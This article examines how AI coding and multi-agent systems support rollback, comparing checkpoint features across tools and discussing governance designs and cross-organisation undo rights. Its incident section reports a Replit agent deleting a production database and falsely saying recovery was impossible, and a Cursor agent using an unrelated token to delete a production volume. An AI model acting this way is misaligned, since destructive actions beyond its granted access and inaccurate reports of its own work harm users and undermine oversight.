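Cursor describes its checkpoints as automatic snapshots of its agent's changes to the code. They don't include a user's own edits. A reply in *Cursor 3*, a thread on the company's forum, confirms that checkpoints work the same way in the newer version and roll back file changes made since a chosen prompt.

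Gemini CLI has two undo commands. Google's *Checkpointing* describes `/restore`, which is off by default. Once enabled, Gemini CLI saves all the project's files, the conversation and the pending tool call whenever the user approves a file change. Restoring brings back all three, so if the Planner was about to save "5,000 units", Gemini CLI proposes saving it again, and the user has to notice that the number is wrong. The second command, `/rewind`, is closer to Claude Code's. According to Google's *Rewind*, it can restore the conversation and reverse changes made by the agent's editing tools, but not those made through the shell tool or by hand.

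None of these functions reverses an effect on another company's computer. The table covers the case where one main agent does all the work and the user restores as much as possible.

| System | Conversation | Files | Shell changes to files | Effects that remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LangGraph | If it is part of the graph's state | No, unless their contents are part of the state | No | Reservation, report, order, messages |
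| Claude Code | Yes | Those its editing tools changed | No | Order, messages |
| Cursor | Not specified | Those its agent changed | Not specified | Order, messages, perhaps the Planner's figure |
| Gemini CLI, `/restore` | Yes | All files in the project | Yes, within the project | Order, messages |
| Gemini CLI, `/rewind` | Yes | Those its editing tools changed | No | Order, messages |

In the best case, the company removes the Planner's figure, the reservation and the report. Removing the reservation and the report doesn't help, because buying 500 units at the true price also requires a €6,000 reservation. The supplier still has the order, which is the most expensive mistake.

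Rollback will often restore even less in a pipeline with several agents. When a main agent in Claude Code hands part of a task to a subagent, rewinding usually doesn't restore the files the subagent edited. Cursor has had the same problem. In *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*, a user of a March 2026 version reported that restoring a checkpoint reversed only the main agent's changes, and a forum reply called this a known issue and recommended using Git to undo the rest. If subagents had played the Bookkeeper and the Reporter in either tool, the reservation and the report would probably have remained too. Cursor's cloud agents don't show a restore button, and a reply in *Restore Checkpoint not an option* says this is by design.

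Changes that shell commands make to local files are easier to undo than these gaps suggest. Cline's *Checkpoints* describes a coding agent that saves the project's files every time it edits one or runs a command. Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, takes a checkpoint before running terminal commands that commonly destroy data, such as those that delete or overwrite files.

Restoring more files isn't always better, though. Gemini CLI's `/restore` would also erase a colleague's later correction to the supplier's phone number. GitHub describes a more cautious rule for Copilot CLI, its own agent for the command line: it skips any file whose contents no longer match what Copilot last wrote. That would save the new phone number, but if the price is in the same file, it would save the wrong price as well. (The same help page also warns that rewinding reverts the whole workspace, including manual edits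 and shell changes. Both descriptions can't be right, so users should try it on a copy first.)

According to Cline's documentation, with checkpoints "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero". This is close to true for code that nobody has used yet, but Bhatia and Neuman worry that this kind of reassurance could make developers careless.

Claude Code keeps file snapshots for only the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. The longest silent failure in Wu's personal-assistant system lasted 60 days, so snapshots kept on that schedule could be deleted before anyone noticed such a failure.

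### Two deleted databases

Vanlightly recounts that in July 2025 Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live production database. Lemkin recovered it with a rollback, though the agent had told him this was impossible.

The current product offers more than most coding tools. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* lists files, conversation, configuration, the agent's memory and the contents of connected databases among the things a checkpoint saves. But a rollback restores databases only if the user selects that option, and the option covers only the development database. Restoring a production database to an earlier time is a separate procedure. Somebody in Lemkin's position today would have to know about it, because the ordinary rollback would restore the app's files but not the production database.

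PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, lost its production database in April 2026. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on Railway, a hosting platform. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* quotes at length from posts by the founder, Jer Crane. In his account, events unfolded as follows:

1. During a routine task, the agent found that a credential didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume on Railway.
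2. It took an access token from an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the token for managing web domains and didn't know that it also allowed deletions.
3. A single request deleted the production database in nine seconds, with no confirmation step. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they went too.
4. Within ten minutes, Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, who replied that this shouldn't have been possible.
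5. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.
6. Crane later confirmed that the data had been recovered.

Reports disagree about how much PocketOS lost, probably partly because of the gap between the last two steps. A report based on the posts would say the company had no usable backup on Railway, while one written after the recovery would say it had its data back.

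A Cursor checkpoint couldn't have helped, because the agent deleted the volume on Railway's computers, not a file in the project. The backups weren't in stable storage, because they were inside the volume and couldn't survive its deletion. A token restricted to web domains or a STRATUS-style rule that rejects irreversible actions would have prevented the deletion.

Neither agent judged the damage well. Replit's agent underestimated what its user could recover, and the PocketOS agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment.

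Both incidents involved one agent's destructive action, so they mainly test backups. Recovering the database restored the missing data, but even a perfect backup wouldn't cancel the order in the restocking pipeline, where nothing is missing. Neither incident shows whether anyone can repair a chain of agents that have acted on one another's outputs.

### Rollback in designs and in practice

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examines 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. It finds that the literature focuses more on accumulating and retrieving this information than on governing, recovering or deleting it, and calls rollback the rarest capability in this cycle.

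The survey draws on four collections of research papers, covering work from 2023 to 2026, and adds some older foundational studies. A work qualified if, for example, it built a way of storing lasting state, offered a relevant benchmark or documented a failure that such storage causes. The survey excludes agent applications that merely used an existing memory system, so it describes research rather than counting products. Rollback would also look rare partly because many of the works didn't need it. For example, a benchmark that tests whether an agent remembers a user's birthday doesn't need an undo function.

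Developers get no credit for building recovery when a benchmark scores only the answer. Ding and colleagues therefore propose a protocol that scores how a system changes and recovers its stored state. Their pilot illustrated which necessary records current memory software doesn't provide.

Rollback is much easier to specify than to provide. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) argues that existing permission systems are too limited for agents because they can only allow or deny a request. Its proposed control layer could also pause the agent, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it, or roll back an effect that has already committed. It could intervene at seven points, from planning to writing the audit record.

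In this design, one component makes the decision, and existing controls on networks, identities, devices and data carry it out. Those controls could stop the Buyer from placing another order, but a "rollback" command could reverse the first order only if the supplier had a cancellation function.

Tallam tested an implementation of the decision-making core. It restricted delegated permissions correctly and produced audit records that allowed reconstruction in every trial, and each decision took less than ten microseconds. These results support the permission and audit parts of the design. Tallam leaves testing the full system with live agents to later work, so no one has yet measured how often its rollbacks would succeed.

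### When the agents belong to different organisations

PocketOS had to wait more than 30 hours because the volume was on another company's computers. Crane could ask for a recovery, but only Railway could find out whether one was possible. The restocking company will likewise depend on its supplier, which has less reason to help than Railway did because it has a valid order for €60,000.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three settings according to the rules that interacting agents can be assumed to share:

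| Setting | Who sets the rules | Restocking example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singular governance | One organisation governs all the agents | The company's own Reader, Planner, Bookkeeper, Buyer and Mailer |
| Federated governance | Several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment | The Buyer orders from the supplier's agent on a marketplace they have both joined |
| Open environment | No central authority | The Buyer finds an unknown supplier's agent on the internet |

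As agents move from the first setting to the third, the organisation that deployed them can use fewer of the controls. Reid and colleagues want organisations to identify their setting before they decide whether to deploy. The setting determines who can order an undo, who pays for it and what happens if somebody misuses it.

**Who may order an undo.** Inside the company, a manager can have the Planner's figure corrected without asking anyone else. On a marketplace, the rules could let a buyer cancel its own order until dispatch, but they shouldn't let it change the supplier's stock records directly, because other customers' orders may already depend on them. Aire instead sends the supplier a correction that the supplier can apply to its own data. The supplier's system could verify a cancellation right included in the Buyer's token, but only if the supplier had agreed to accept such tokens.

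With an unknown supplier in an open environment, the company may have only the terms of sale to rely on. It can't assume the supplier's agent will understand a correction, or that anyone will reply before the goods leave the warehouse.

A company has more reason to check prices if it has to pay for cancelled orders. In an invented example, a check costs the company €1 per order and always catches mistakes. Without it, 2% of orders are wrong, and each cancellation costs the supplier €200 in repacking. If cancellations are free, skipping the check saves the company €1 per order and costs the supplier an average of €4. If the company has to pay the €200, it bears that €4 average cost itself to save €1.

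A fee that covers the supplier's actual costs would work better than free cancellation. If the fee were much higher, a company might keep goods it doesn't need or delay reporting a mistake while it looks for a cheaper way out. The rules also have to divide the cost when both sides contributed to the mistake, for instance if the supplier's page displayed the price so badly that many agents misread it.

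Someone could abuse a right to undo mistakes by using it to change their mind for free. Suppose the company correctly orders 500 units at €12.00 each, and the next day another supplier offers them for €11.00. The company could save €500 by falsely blaming an agent, cancelling the order and switching suppliers. By then, the first supplier has reserved the stock and perhaps turned away another customer.

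The supplier could demand evidence. In a real misreading, the supplier's records would show a price of €12.00, and the company's log would show that the Reader recorded €1.20 before the Buyer ordered. But the company controls that log and could write the false entry after the price changed. A tamper-evident record like the one Tallam proposes would make later changes visible, but it wouldn't stop a company from deliberately recording a wrong price in advance as an excuse to cancel. A short cancellation period with a fee would probably do more to discourage this.

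Attackers could also misuse the right, and Ding and colleagues list rollback as a new target for them. An attacker who took over the Buyer could cancel good orders or restore an old permission that the company had withdrawn. Requiring a second person or system to approve large reversals would limit the damage, but it would slow an honest correction while the supplier is packing the order.

A marketplace operator could settle such disputes if the members had given it that power, but in an open environment there may be no one to do so. A company whose Buyer deals with unknown suppliers should therefore treat every order as irreversible and check the price before the order goes out.
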